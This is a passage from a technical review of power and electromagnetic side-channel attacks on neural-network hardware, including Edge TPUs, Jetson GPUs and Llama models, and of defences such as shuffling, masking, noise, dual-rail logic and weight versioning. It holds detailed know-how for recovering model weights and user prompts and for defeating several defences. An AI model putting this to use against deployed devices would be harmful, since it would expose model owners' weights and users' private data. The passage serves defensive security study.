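For each pixel, the program first looks up whether the pixel is important. If it is, the program runs the MAC. Otherwise, it reads a random bit to decide whether to run the MAC or skip it. An important pixel takes one check and a MAC, an unimportant pixel that isn't skipped takes two checks and a MAC, and a skipped pixel takes only two checks. These three cases differ in length and shape in the power trace.

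Casalino and colleagues slid a sample of each pattern along the trace and labelled every step with the best match. From the labels, they could tell which pixels the device had skipped and set those to zero when predicting partial sums. They then cut out the important MACs and joined them together. The shortened traces lined up because these MACs always run in the same order. The important pixels should also be in the same positions in every trace, so an attacker can check the labels by keeping the largest group of traces with matching positions and discarding the rest.

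The test network had five neurons in its first layer, each with 32 inputs, and the team attacked the second to eighth weights of each neuron. They kept unimportant pixels half the time and counted a weight as recovered if its guessing entropy reached zero bits over five sets of 50,000 traces. Without MACPruning, CPA recovered 34 of the 35 weights. With it, CPA recovered only 3 of the 25 important weights, so the defence worked against the attack it was designed for. After sorting the traces by pattern, the team recovered 24 of the 25. The remaining one was the weight they had also failed to recover from the unprotected network.

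They also unexpectedly recovered all ten unimportant weights. On this processor, a weight can still leak while the next MAC is running. Each of the ten came just before an important weight, so its leakage ended up in the pieces of trace that the team had kept. They calculated that the number of traces needed doubles with each additional unimportant weight in between. An attacker could probably avoid this doubling by cutting out the unimportant MACs as well. The labels show when each one ran, which is in half of the traces, so this should take only about twice as many traces.

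The experiment was small and favoured the attacker in some ways. The chip ran at 7.37 MHz on a board made for power measurements, whereas Ding and colleagues used EM traces at 168 MHz. For each weight, the team assumed the attacker already knew all the earlier ones, and they left out the first weight of each neuron, which is harder to identify. A different implementation might also produce less distinct patterns. However, the attack on the unprotected network had the same advantages, and the defence made almost no difference once the team sorted the traces.

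### Why removing the branches is not enough

A programmer could remove the branch that separates important pixels from unimportant ones. Casalino and colleagues describe a version that combines the importance map and the random bit into one decision, then calls a routine that runs or skips the MAC. An important MAC then looks exactly like an unimportant one that the device happens to run.

But a skipped MAC still looks different from one that runs, and the device never skips an important one. The attacker can label each step as run or skipped and compare traces, and any pixel skipped even once is unimportant. If the device keeps unimportant pixels half the time, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of going 20 traces without a skip. The attacker can reconstruct the map from a few dozen well-labelled traces and continue as before. Casalino and colleagues worked this out on paper and did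 not test it experimentally, but it follows directly from keeping the important pixels every time, which is how MACPruning preserves accuracy.

Dropping the map would remove this clue but reduce accuracy further, and the attacker could still see which MACs the device skipped. The remaining option is to disguise each skip by running the multiplication and discarding the product. Every MAC would then take the same time, so the traces would line up without sorting and the device would save no work. Only the missing terms in the partial sums would still protect the device, and an attacker who chooses the images could cancel their effect by setting the unimportant pixels to zero.

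## Noise generators, constant-power logic and varying clocks

A device can also change its power draw by adding random consumption or by evening out the part that depends on the data. Varying the clock or the supply voltage changes both the size and the timing of the power peaks. Most experience with these methods comes from ciphers, and they have rarely been tested on neural networks.

### What added noise buys

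Combining the 28/ρ² rule with the formula for noise gives the number of traces an attack needs at a given SNR:

number of traces ≈ (28/ρ₀²) · (1 + 1/SNR)

For a perfect leakage model, ρ₀ is 1. The table shows what happens as the defender repeatedly multiplies the noise variance by ten.

| SNR | Traces needed | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | – |
| 1 | 56 | 1.8 times |
| 0.1 | 308 | 5.5 times |
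| 0.01 | 2,828 | 9.2 times |
| 0.001 | 28,028 | 9.9 times |

The counts are too low for neural networks, because wrong guesses also correlate with the traces, but the ratios are a reasonable guide. On a chip with little noise, the first tenfold increase in noise barely changes the number of traces an attacker needs. Once the SNR is low, each further tenfold increase multiplies that number by about ten.

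The attacker can undo the added noise by running the same input m times and averaging the traces, which divides the noise variance by m. Ten repetitions therefore cancel a tenfold increase in variance. Averaging doesn't reduce the total number of runs. At an SNR of 0.001, the attacker still needs about 28,000 runs but can store them as 2,800 averaged traces.

Averaging traces from repeated runs doesn't work the same way against masking, because the device draws new shares for every run, and averaging the traces averages the shares along with the noise. At low SNR, a tenfold increase in noise variance therefore multiplies the number of traces needed by about 100 with two shares and 1,000 with three. Masking amplifies existing noise but doesn't create any, so a masked design on a chip with little noise may still need a noise source.

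### Circuits that draw random power

On an FPGA, the usual noise source is a ring oscillator, a loop containing an odd number of inverters. Its signal never settles, so the loop keeps switching and drawing power until the device turns it off.

How the device switches the oscillators matters as much as how many it has. Suppose it has 100 and runs 50 on average. If it turns each one on or off independently, the variance is 25, in units of one oscillator's power squared. If it instead runs a random number of them, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, the variance is 850 for the same average power. Using one random bit to switch all 100 together gives 2,500, but the attacker could then sort the traces into a high and a low group and subtract the difference.

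The noise also has to change quickly, because an attacker can measure a slowly varying level just before the target operation and subtract it, or filter it out. The heat from ring oscillators is a drawback on a masked chip, since heating removed the first-order protection of the rebuilt ModuloNET.

*Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (Yan, Chang and Zhang, 2023) proposes a more selective noise generator, AIAShield, for neural networks on FPGAs. It borrows from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to mislead a classifier. As Sanjaya and colleagues describe it, the defender first trains a surrogate for the model an attacker would use to interpret the traces, then calculates which noise would mislead it. Ring oscillators add this noise during inference.

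This could take less power than random noise, but that depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the real attack. An attacker with a copy of the protected device could train on traces that already contain the noise. AIAShield targets attacks that use machine learning, and noise chosen to confuse a classifier isn't necessarily the best against CPA.

Yan and colleagues argue that older defences fail against machine-learning attacks. They say that masking can't split non-linear functions into independent shares without a large overhead, and that learned attacks get around masking by using higher statistical moments, such as the variance. These claims about masking are too strong. The masked ReLUs described earlier do compute on shares, and an attacker who uses higher moments still has to overcome the multiplied noise. Their objection to random waiting times is more convincing, because convolutional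 networks can recognize a pattern wherever it occurs in a trace.

Other generators come from cryptography. An active fence surrounds a cipher circuit with ring oscillators and controls them with a sensor that detects small changes in the supply voltage. It is meant for FPGAs shared by several customers, where one customer can build a voltage sensor and record another's power consumption without touching the board. Sanjaya and colleagues also report a comparison in which injecting noise into the supply voltage increased the number of traces an attack needed by up to 37 times. On-chip voltage regulators worked well against an attacker measuring from outside but less well against a remote one.

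There is little evidence for noise generators on neural networks. In their survey of defences for deep-learning hardware, Mohammadi and colleagues cite only AIAShield under noise injection.

Useful computation can also serve as noise, as with the neurons that Brosch and colleagues ran in parallel. *Defending Side Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel Level Parallelization* (2025) tested an accelerator that computes several channels of a convolutional layer at once, so that their power draws overlap. An attack had an average success rate of about 24% on the small network LeNet-5 and below 4.5% on two larger ones, VGG-16 and MobileNet. The correct value had an average rank above 45 on LeNet-5 and between 100 and 130 on the others, compared with about 128 for random guessing of an 8-bit weight.

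### Dual-rail precharge logic

Constant-power logic is meant to remove the signal rather than cover it with noise. MaskedNet used it for a single sign bit, but a designer can build a whole circuit from the same kind of paired gates. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) describes the general method, dual-rail precharge logic, in which (1, 0) on a pair of wires stands for 1 and (0, 1) for 0. As in MaskedNet, both wires return to 0 in a precharge phase, and then exactly one rises in the evaluation phase.

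An AND gate, for example, becomes two gates. The first computes a AND b for the "true" wire. The second computes (not a) OR (not b) for the "false" wire, using the inverted copies of a and b that the circuit already carries. The true wire rises if a and b are both 1, and the false wire rises in the other three cases. Inverting a bit takes no gate, because the circuit can swap the two wires. There are no glitches, because signals only rise during evaluation and only fall during precharge.

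Dual-rail precharge logic has twice as many wires as ordinary logic and spends part of every cycle precharging. It also switches even when the data has not changed. An ordinary wire carrying random bits goes from 0 to 1 in one cycle out of four on average, whereas a dual-rail pair charges one of its wires in every cycle, which takes about four times as much energy for the same load.

In practice, the two wires of a pair differ slightly in length and in what they connect to, so one takes more charge than the other. If the difference is 5% of the charge on a single wire, the data-dependent part of the power draw is a twentieth of what it would be with unpaired wires. Its variance falls by a factor of 400, and at low SNR the attacker needs about 400 times as many traces. A 1% difference would give a factor of 10,000. The protection therefore depends heavily on the layout of the wires, which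 makes the method difficult on an FPGA, where the designer can't shape individual transistors and has limited control over the wiring.

The remaining leakage no longer follows the Hamming weight. The true wire takes more charge in some pairs and the false wire in others, so the differences partly cancel over a whole word. If eight pairs have imbalances of equal size and random direction, the squared correlation with the Hamming weight is on average an eighth of what a perfect model would achieve. An attacker using the Hamming-weight model would then typically need about eight times as many traces as one who had learned the imbalances from a second device or targeted the most unbalanced bit.

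Timing can also leak information, even with perfectly matched wires. Suppose a reaches the AND gate before b. If a is 0, the OR gate on the false side can switch immediately, but if a is 1, both gates have to wait for b. When the gate draws current therefore depends on a.

Some three-phase designs reduce the need to match the wires. They charge both wires, discharge one during evaluation, then discharge the other. Both wires go through a full cycle whatever the bit's value, so the total charge is the same even if the wires differ. The extra phase takes time, and the order in which the wires discharge still depends on the data.

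In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied dual-rail precharge logic to a systolic array, a grid of MAC units that pass data to their neighbours at each clock cycle. This is demanding because the designer has to double and balance the parts of every multiplier in the grid, and a standard 8-bit multiplier contains 64 AND gates and 56 small adders.

More specialized circuits may do better. *Periphery-Aware Power Side-Channel Hardening for Digital CIM-BNN Accelerators* studies a binarized network on a chip that computes inside its memory and adds up products by counting 1 bits. An ordinary binary counter flips three bits when it goes from 3 (011) to 4 (100), but only one when it goes from 4 to 5 (101), so its power draw reveals the count. Of the several modified counters it compared, those that equalized the Hamming weight and Hamming distance, combined with duplicated circuitry to even out the power,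 performed better than traditional dual-rail logic. *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, which also studies in-memory accelerators, proposes balancing the signal paths and, as a separate defence, reducing the leakage from glitches.

Dual-rail logic evens out the power that transistors use when they switch, but idle transistors also leak a small current that depends on the stored bits. An attacker who can stop the clock can measure this current for as long as they like and average out the noise. This attack suits neural networks because their weights may stay in the same registers for many cycles. Sanjaya and colleagues describe two countermeasures from cryptography. One is a circuit that detects a stopped clock, and the other is a form of dual-rail logic that encodes each bit in the order in which its two wires switch, so that no data-dependent state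 remains once the clock stops. An FPGA version of this logic, running a small cipher, showed no exploitable leakage in a t-test.

A power supply can also hide a circuit's power consumption without changing its logic. A constant current source, for example, draws the same current from outside whatever the protected circuit is doing. If only a hundredth of the variation gets through, the variance of the signal falls by a factor of 10,000. The attacker then needs up to 10,000 times as many traces if most of the noise comes from the measuring equipment. The increase is smaller if most of the noise comes from other circuits behind the same supply, because their noise shrinks along with the signal.

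### Changing the clock and the voltage

A randomly varying clock shifts operations in time, much as random delays do. Suppose each cycle lasts either 10 or 12 nanoseconds, with equal probability, and the attacker aligns the traces at the start of the inference. After one cycle, half the traces still line up, so by the 1/p̂² rule CPA needs four times as many traces. After 100 cycles, about 8% share the most common timing, and CPA needs about 158 times as many. After 10,000 cycles, it needs about 15,700 times as many. On average, the inference takes 10% longer than it would with a constant 10-nanosecond cycle.

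The protection therefore builds up during inference and is weakest at the start, but an attack on a neural network normally begins with the first weights of the first layer. The same weakness helped attackers break an FPGA version of AES that used a randomized clock. They recovered part of the key from fewer than 500 traces by sampling the power much faster than the chip's clock, synchronizing the traces, and targeting the first round of encryption, before much randomness had built up.

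*Pareto Frequency-Aware Power Side-Channel Countermeasure Exploration on CNN Systolic Array* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2023) explores countermeasures that take frequency into account on a systolic array for convolutional networks. If all the MAC units in such an array share a clock, the extra circuitry needed to vary it doesn't grow with the array, whereas dual-rail logic has to double every unit.

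A device can also shift the clock's phase, which moves the start of each cycle by a fraction of its length. With four equally likely phases, a quarter of the traces line up, so an attacker who doesn't realign them needs 16 times as many traces. An attacker who can see the individual clock cycles in the trace can undo the shift.

Changing the supply voltage also changes the size of the power peaks. Dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so it falls by 19% when the voltage drops from 1 volt to 0.9 volts. But voltage regulators react slowly compared with a chip's clock, so the power consumption drifts slowly. On FPGAs with randomly changing voltage and frequency, this drift hindered attacks until researchers removed it with a high-pass filter, which restored most of the leakage.

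Island-based random dynamic voltage scaling splits a chip into regions and varies each region's voltage independently, so that no single correction fits the whole trace. *Island-based random dynamic voltage scaling vs ML-enhanced power side-channel attacks* presents a machine-learning attack that works against up to three independent voltages. Against four, the attack failed with 200,000 traces of a cipher. This is encouraging, but each trace of a neural network would contain many more similar operations for the attacker to learn from.

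### Parasite

CPA also fails if the attacker doesn't know the input to the layer under attack. *Parasite* (Chabanne, Danger and colleagues, 2022) therefore puts a small convolutional network in front of the input layer, which passes on the image with a small error. The device uses a different one of these "parasites" for each run, so the first layer multiplies its weights by numbers that the attacker knows only approximately. A defence for edge TPUs varies the weights instead, by switching between several versions of them.

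The idea grew out of a defence against a mathematical attack. ReLU networks divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function in each, and an attacker can work out the weights by using the network's outputs to find the boundaries between regions. In *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020) inserted fixed parasitic layers to complicate these boundaries. *Software protections for artificial neural networks*, a thesis on the method, explains that the later version changes the parasitic layers at every run because fixed ones don't stop power or EM attacks.

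Chabanne and colleagues tested an attack on MobileNetV2, which had an accuracy of 71.41%, but only in simulation, with 128 traces and perfect measuring conditions for the attacker. When the error had a standard deviation of 0.1, the extracted copy reached only 12.9% accuracy. When it was 0.01, the copy matched the original's accuracy, so the parasite gave no useful protection. The extracted weights were less accurate in deeper layers because errors in one layer carry over to the next.

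More traces would probably weaken the result at 0.1 as well. If the parasites' errors are independent of the image and average to zero, the attacker can average them away like other noise. The error in an estimated weight is then proportional to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker would need about 12,800 traces at a standard deviation of 0.1 to do as well as with 128 traces at 0.01. If the errors don't average to zero, the attacker's estimates would converge to the combined effect of the first layer and an average parasite, which may still be enough to make a working copy of the network.

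## Protecting edge TPUs, GPUs and language models

Most of the defences so far change a chip's circuits or its lowest-level software. A company that puts its network on a finished accelerator usually can't change either, because the manufacturer has already decided how the chip runs a network. These accelerators include Google's Edge TPU, a low-power chip that multiplies matrices for neural networks, and the graphics processors (GPUs) on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras.

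### Why earlier defences do not fit finished accelerators

The 2026 version of *No TPU Left Behind*, by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, explains why earlier defences don't work on an Edge TPU. Shuffling assumes that a device runs its multiplications one after another, but a TPU or GPU runs many at once. MACPruning needs a device that can skip individual operations. Masking needs low-level instructions or circuits for handling shares, and dual-rail logic and varying clocks must be designed into the chip.

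The Edge TPU is especially restrictive. It has no conditional instructions, so a program can't branch on a random bit. Developers must also use Google's compiler, which accepts only 8-bit weights, fixed-size arrays and the chip's built-in operations.

GPUs are programmable, so a developer could write masked software for one, but the software would lose much of the GPU's speed. The fastest circuits on a modern GPU, the Tensor Cores, multiply small matrices of short numbers, such as 8-bit integers. Arithmetic shares must be as wide as the final sum. If the sum takes 32 bits, each 8-bit input becomes two 32-bit shares, or eight bytes, and the Tensor Cores have about eight times as much to multiply.

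For convolutional layers, *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) suggests starting each running total at the bias instead of zero, which adds much less overhead. With 16-bit weights and biases, the attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which takes 2³² guesses instead of 2¹⁶. This only makes the start of each kernel (the small grid of weights) harder to attack. It also doesn't work for 8-bit networks in Nvidia's software, which stores their biases as floating-point numbers.

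### Parallel execution as protection

Even without a special defence, a GPU's parallel computations create noise. On an FPGA, Brosch and colleagues could no longer attack neurons through the chip's total power consumption once eight or more ran in parallel, but they expected a small EM probe to do better. In BarraCUDA, which supports this expectation, Horvath and colleagues placed such a probe over the GPUs of two Jetson boards and recovered weights from the first layers of an image-recognition network. They found where and when the GPU leaked by using a board loaded with weights they had chosen.

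Recovering an 8-bit weight on one of the boards, the Jetson Orin Nano, took about 300,000 traces on average. Processing 16 images at once instead of one raised the number of threads (parallel copies of the program) from 512 to 7,232, but the attack still succeeded with 500,000 traces. A GPU divides its threads into groups of 32, called warps, and each scheduler issues instructions to one warp at a time, so the threads can't all run at once. Most of the extra threads therefore lengthened the inference rather than adding noise.

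Computing time was a bigger obstacle than noise. Collecting the traces for single images took a day, but each weight then needed about five minutes of calculation. At that rate, a million weights would take more than nine years on one machine, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines. The team told Nvidia about the attack, and the company recommended that users prevent physical access.

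In *Kraken* (March 2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extended the attack to Tensor Cores. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer (32 kernels of 3 × 3) of a small network on the Jetson Orin Nano. To place the probe, they photographed the chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon, and looked for the blocks containing the registers that the Tensor Cores write to.

The attack succeeded partly because it treated the parallel threads as signal. One Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weights by 16 different sets of inputs and writes the 16 results to registers at about the same time. The attacker knows all the inputs, so for each guess at a weight they can predict the bit flips in all 16 registers and add them up:

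P = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

where HDᵢ is the Hamming distance between the old and new values of register i. If the 16 results leak equally and independently, predicting their sum instead of one of them multiplies ρ² by 16 and divides the number of traces by 16. The parallel neurons on Brosch and colleagues' FPGA were harder to attack because each used a different unknown weight, so the attacker couldn't predict their combined power.

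An attack took about 100,000 traces on average, although the same passage of the paper also gives 300,000. It required chosen inputs because each result depended on four kernel weights, and guessing them together would have taken 2³² guesses. The team set three of the four inputs to zero, which left one 8-bit weight and 256 guesses. An attacker can easily do this in the first layer, but can't directly set the inputs to later layers. Horvath and colleagues say recovering a complete network is still challenging.

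A desktop or data-centre GPU has many more of these blocks, and a large network may use all of them. The BarraCUDA paper suggests that an attacker could use several probes to record the blocks in parallel, at a higher cost, but does not test this.

### Weight reuse

A network uses most of its weights many times during one inference. A 3 × 3 kernel fits into a 28 × 28 image at 26 × 26 = 676 positions, and the device multiplies each kernel weight by a different pixel at each position. A language model uses the weights in its main matrices once for every token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt, so 1,000 times for a 1,000-token prompt. A fully connected layer in an image network uses each weight only once per inference, unless the device processes several images together.

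Kraken combines several moments in a trace that depend on the same weight. With two moments, the attacker adds the measurements, squares the result, and correlates it with the sum of the two predictions. With three moments, the correct value of one weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces. That is a tenth of the average without combining, but the result comes from a single weight, so the typical gain may be smaller. The probe's position also limits how many moments an attacker can use, because each position picks up only some of the computations. Horvath and colleagues call this a higher-order attack because the calculation resembles attacks on masking, but here it only reduces the number of traces needed.

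Weight reuse can reduce the number of traces needed to break any hiding defence, but evaluations often count traces in tests that use each weight only once. The attacks on ShuffleV and PermuteV, for example, targeted a single weighted sum. If m uses of a weight leak equally and their noise is independent, an attacker who combines them needs only about 1/m as many traces. An attacker who needs a million traces with one use would then need about 1,500 with 676 uses.

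If a layer shuffles its operations across 64 time slots, for example, an attacker who adds up the power in those slots needs 64 times as many traces as without shuffling. But if the layer uses the weight at 676 positions, an attacker who also combines those uses needs less than a tenth of the traces required to attack a single use without shuffling. Shuffling still multiplies the traces needed for the combined attack by 64, but the starting number is much lower. Combining uses also offsets added noise if the noise changes between uses. A convolutional layer therefore needs much stronger hiding than a fully connected layer to force an attacker to collect as many traces.

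### Interchangeable weights on an Edge TPU

Kurian and colleagues couldn't change the chip, so they changed the network. They assume the attacker knows the architecture, which Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2024) had already extracted from an Edge TPU. In their defence, each protected layer has several versions of its weights, and the device picks one at random for every inference. Any version of a layer works with any version of the next. With V versions of each of L layers, there are V^L possible networks, so eight versions of each of two layers give 64.

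Training makes the versions interchangeable. For each small batch of training images, the software picks one version of every layer at random, runs the images through that combination and updates only the chosen weights. The versions could still end up nearly identical, so the quantity that training minimizes has a second term:

total loss = classification loss + λ · similarity

The similarity is the sum, over all pairs of versions of a layer, of the cosine of the angle between their weights. It is 1 for two versions that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A larger λ pushes the versions further apart. (The paper's formula has a minus sign in front of λ, which would reward similarity, but its appendix describes the term as a penalty.)

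The TPU can't execute instructions like "if the random number is 2, use version 2", so Kurian and colleagues used arithmetic to select the version. For three versions X, Y and Z, the program receives a random selector such as (0, 1, 0) and computes 0·X + 1·Y + 0·Z = Y. This works in fully connected layers, but the compiler requires the weights in convolutional layers to be constants. There, the TPU runs the convolution with every version, in random order, and multiplies the outputs by the selector.

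### The bound on the t-score

The defence is meant to reduce leakage by adding variance. Suppose a fixed input draws 10 units of power with one version of a layer and 14 with the other. Over many runs, the average is 12 and the variance (14 − 10)²/4 = 4, on top of the usual noise. The added variance lowers the t-score. For V versions, Kurian and colleagues derive

t ≤ K / √( A · (V − 1)/V · d² + B )

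Here, d is the Euclidean distance between the weights of the two most similar versions of the layer. K is the difference in average power between fixed and random inputs, A measures how strongly the differences between versions affect the power draw, and B is the remaining noise. A and B shrink as the number of traces grows.

The factor (V − 1)/V is ½ for two versions, ⅔ for three and ⅞ for eight. It never exceeds 1, so adding more versions soon helps little. In one test, two versions reduced a layer's score from 312 to 101. With these figures, the formula predicts a score of 78 for eight versions at the same distance and 73 for an unlimited number. The paper says that security improves quadratically while the overhead grows linearly with the number of versions. However, the added variance grows quadratically with the distance d, not with V. In the layer the team examined most closely, d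 fell as they added versions.

The formula is still useful for planning. A developer can measure the score of the unprotected network and of one with two versions, then estimate the scores for other settings. For three to eight versions of that layer, the predictions were off by about 12 points on average.

### Measured leakage and cost

The team took EM traces of an Edge TPU running three networks: a small fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons for MNIST digits, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs, and a version of EfficientNet, a larger image-recognition network. In EfficientNet, they protected only the first two layers. The table gives the highest t-score in each protected layer, and its last column gives the square of the ratio between the two scores. Because the t-score grows with the square root of the number of traces, this squared ratio is how many times as many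 traces the protected layer needs to reach the same score.

| Layer | Versions | Traces | Score without defence | Score with defence | Increase in traces for the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first | 2 | 100,000 | 155 | 152 | 1.04 times |
| MNIST, second | 2 | 100,000 | 312 | 101 | 9.5 times |
| CIFAR-10, first convolution | 2 | 20,000 | 207 | 186 | 1.2 times |
| CIFAR-10, second convolution | 2 | 20,000 | 542 | 280 | 3.7 times |
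| CIFAR-10, third convolution | 2 | 20,000 | 461 | 184 | 6.3 times |
| CIFAR-10, fourth convolution | 2 | 20,000 | 318 | 178 | 3.2 times |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected layers | 2 | 20,000 | 272 | 20 | 185 times |
| EfficientNet, first convolution | 3 | 20,000 | 511 | 146 | 12 times |
| EfficientNet, second convolution | 3 | 20,000 | 285 | 146 | 3.8 times |

All these scores are far above the threshold of 4.5. The increases are modest except in the fully connected part of the CIFAR-10 network, where λ was 60 instead of the 0.3 used for the other two networks.

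The team then trained the MNIST network with eight versions and a λ of 12,500. In the second layer, most of the trace scored below 4.5, and the peak was slightly above it. The abstract's claim that the defence can hide leakage in most of a network rests on this result. But the test used only 20,000 traces, a fifth as many as the earlier MNIST tests. A score of 4.5 at 20,000 traces corresponds to about 10 at 100,000 and 45 at two million, the number with which several masked designs passed. Strong diversity still reduces leakage considerably, since a drop from 312 to about 10 means that the layer needs almost a thousand times as many traces for the same score. The first layer scored 42, or about 94 at 100,000 traces, compared with 155 without the defence.

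Running several versions slows inference. On MNIST, inference took 3.4 times as long with two versions and up to 5.57 times as long with more, and the stored model was up to 4.33 times as large. EfficientNet took 3.17 times as long (62 milliseconds instead of 19.5), although only two of its layers had extra versions. Its size grew by 4%, because early convolutional layers have few weights. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points in the settings listed, which don't include the one with a λ of 12,500. The abstract gives a change of less than 1% for that setting.

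### Whether an attack would still work

Kurian and colleagues report only t-tests and did not try to recover weights from either a protected or an unprotected TPU, so the defence's effect on a real attack is unknown. Their t-test also compares a fixed input with random inputs, so it can't separate leakage of the weights from leakage of the inputs. They attribute the high scores in the first layer to the inputs, which the defence doesn't protect. They may be right, but the first layer's weights remain untested, and an attack normally starts there. Both studies of Jetson boards also compared a fixed weight with random weights, which would be a better test here.

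The inputs may need protection too. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues present an EM attack on the Edge TPU that recovers the inputs. They point out that edge devices often process biometric data or medical images.

The rule for misaligned traces gives a rough estimate of how many traces a weight-recovery attack might need. In a convolutional layer, the TPU runs every version at each inference, so any given version comes first in one trace out of V. CPA on that position should need about V² times as many traces as without the defence, or nine times as many with three versions. The attacker needs to recover only one version per layer, because training has made them all interchangeable.

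Deeper layers would be harder to attack, because their inputs depend on which versions the device selected earlier. With three versions per layer, the attacker's prediction for the second layer has both the right input and the right position in only one trace out of nine, so the attack would need an estimated 81 times as many traces. That number keeps growing with depth unless the attacker can read the selections from the trace. No one has tested whether this works, but it may be possible because the TPU multiplies one version by 1 and the others by 0, and long runs of zeros draw less power than ordinary data. Weight reuse would also help the attacker, because a version stays the same throughout an inference and all its uses can be combined to identify it.

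The proof behind the bound also shows that the differences between versions cancel in the average power, which then depends on the average of the versions' weights. An attacker who collects enough traces might therefore recover these average weights directly. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a network with these weights, so it's unclear whether it would work.

The averaged weights probably work in the output layer, because averaging them there has the same effect as averaging the scores of several accurate classifiers. Hidden layers are less predictable because of ReLU. If two versions give a neuron sums of 4 and −2, the next layer has learned to work with activations of 4 and 0, but the averaged weights give 1. But the versions have to do the same job, so much of what they have in common is likely to be what the network needs, and averaging preserves it. Kurian and colleagues have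 released their training code, so anyone could check this by averaging the versions and measuring the accuracy, without recording any traces.

The proof also assumes that power varies smoothly with the weights. Under a Hamming-weight leakage model, two different weights can produce quite different bit patterns, and their average power may not match the power of their average weight. CPA might then show a separate peak for each version, as in the estimate based on V².

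### Weights of language models

Large language models have far more weights than the networks in these tests, but an attacker may not need to recover them all. Many developers adapt an open model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so only the additional weights are secret.

The Kraken paper includes a first test on a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on a desktop GPU, an RTX 4090. Horvath and colleagues used an antenna 100 cm away, behind a pane of glass, instead of a probe held against the chip. They recorded two million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged the traces for each input. They then attacked one weight in each of three matrices in the first layer. Out of 5,106 candidates, the correct weight ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

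These ranks are much better than chance, so the signal carries information about the weights. But the attack assumed that the attacker knew the other seven weights in each sum. Without them, the attacker would need up to 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight, by the team's estimate, and would also have to hold the rest of the sum constant. That is difficult in a language model, because the user chooses words and the model converts each one into a fixed list of numbers. The attack also targeted the original model's weights, not LoRA weights. Horvath and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept that isn't yet practical.

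According to the paper, metal shielding would stop this long-range attack without masking or shuffling. Shielding is also one of the few defences that a manufacturer can add around a finished chip. Mohammadi and colleagues list another, analog filters, which smooth out short variations in the power supply. Neither helps much once an attacker can open the case and place a probe inside. Horvath and colleagues recommend masking or shuffling for that situation, but they didn't test either on a GPU.

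### Words and prompts of language models

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* that a language model's EM emissions can also reveal what a user is writing about. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer without a large GPU, and trained a neural network to interpret the EM traces. With 97.2% accuracy, the network identified which of 50 sensitive words, such as names of diseases, the model was generating.

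The leakage came from the model's last step, which multiplies the hidden state (a list of 2,048 numbers) by a matrix with one row for each of 128,256 tokens. The attack could also reconstruct the hidden state and, from it, the general meaning of the prompt.

An attacker who wants a model's weights can collect more traces of the same secret, but a user's conversation may happen only once. The attacker can still train beforehand on another device, as the team did with about 2,400 traces per word. To protect conversations, a hiding defence therefore has to keep a single trace from revealing much, even to an attacker who has trained on protected traces.

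Alhalawani and colleagues suggest three defences but test none. One is shielding, and another is computing the rows of the final multiplication in random order. Random ordering would break the alignment between traces, but the device would still process the same secret hidden state 128,256 times, once for each row. Also shuffling the 2,048 multiplications within each row may be more effective, since each uses a different part of the hidden state.

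The last suggestion is to mask the hidden state and the matrix. Llama's matrix is public, so the device would only need to split the hidden state into shares. With two shares, it would multiply by the matrix's roughly 263 million weights twice. It would then have to find the highest of 128,256 scores without recombining the shares, which takes a masked comparison for almost every token in the vocabulary. Masking this step alone wouldn't be enough, because the model feeds each generated token back in as its next input. If the rest of the model runs unmasked, the token could leak there instead.

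## Combined countermeasures and how to compare cost and security figures

Hiding lowers the SNR of each measurement, and masking amplifies any noise present, so it makes sense to combine them. A rule of thumb in cryptography is that several low-overhead defences protect better than one high-overhead defence. The rule holds only if the attacker has to overcome them all at once.

### Adding shuffling to a masked network

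Dubey and colleagues added shuffling to the version of BoMaNet with the Kogge-Stone adder to make second-order attacks harder. In each layer, the hardware starts at a random neuron, continues to the last and wraps around to the first. This only requires a random starting address for the memory that holds the weights, so it adds 16 lookup tables and 10 flip-flops, an increase of less than 0.2%. The order of the multiplications within each neuron stays the same. Shuffling those too would have required unbiased random numbers below 784, which take a varying amount of time to generate because 784 isn't a power of two.

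With 1,024 starting points, the N² rule predicts that an attacker who looks at a single time slot needs about a million times as many traces. The adder handles both shares of a sum together, so shuffling moves them together. An attacker could therefore compute the second-order signal in every slot and add up the results, which would reduce the factor to about 1,024. The starting point may also leak, since every step of a layer depends on it.

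The paper contains little evidence for the combined protection. Dubey and colleagues write in the introduction that shuffling raises second-order security to at least three million traces, but their results include no second-order test of the shuffled design. They ran first-order t-tests, in which shuffling lowered the scores in the input layer. They also converted two million traces to frequencies, because this can undo random timing, and found no first-order leakage.

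Even a second-order test that found no leakage in three million traces wouldn't show what shuffling contributed, because the unshuffled BoMaNet had already passed one with a million. A better experiment would start from a second-order attack that works, such as the one on MaskedNet, which took 3,700 traces. A factor of 1,024 would raise that to about 3.8 million, which is few enough to test.

### Three ways to shuffle shares

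Azouaoui, Bronchain and colleagues (2022) studied the same combination for ciphers in *Bitslice Masking and Improved Shuffling*. They found that the benefit depends on whether the shares of a value are shuffled together. Suppose a device shuffles N operations, each on n shares. If the shares stay together, the attacker needs N times as many traces as with masking alone. If each share has its own random order, the attacker has to locate every share separately, and the factor becomes Nⁿ. If all nN shares are shuffled in a single order, the factor is the number of ways to choose n items from nN. The table gives the factors for 16 operations.

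| How the device shuffles | Two shares | Three shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of a value stay together | 16 | 16 |
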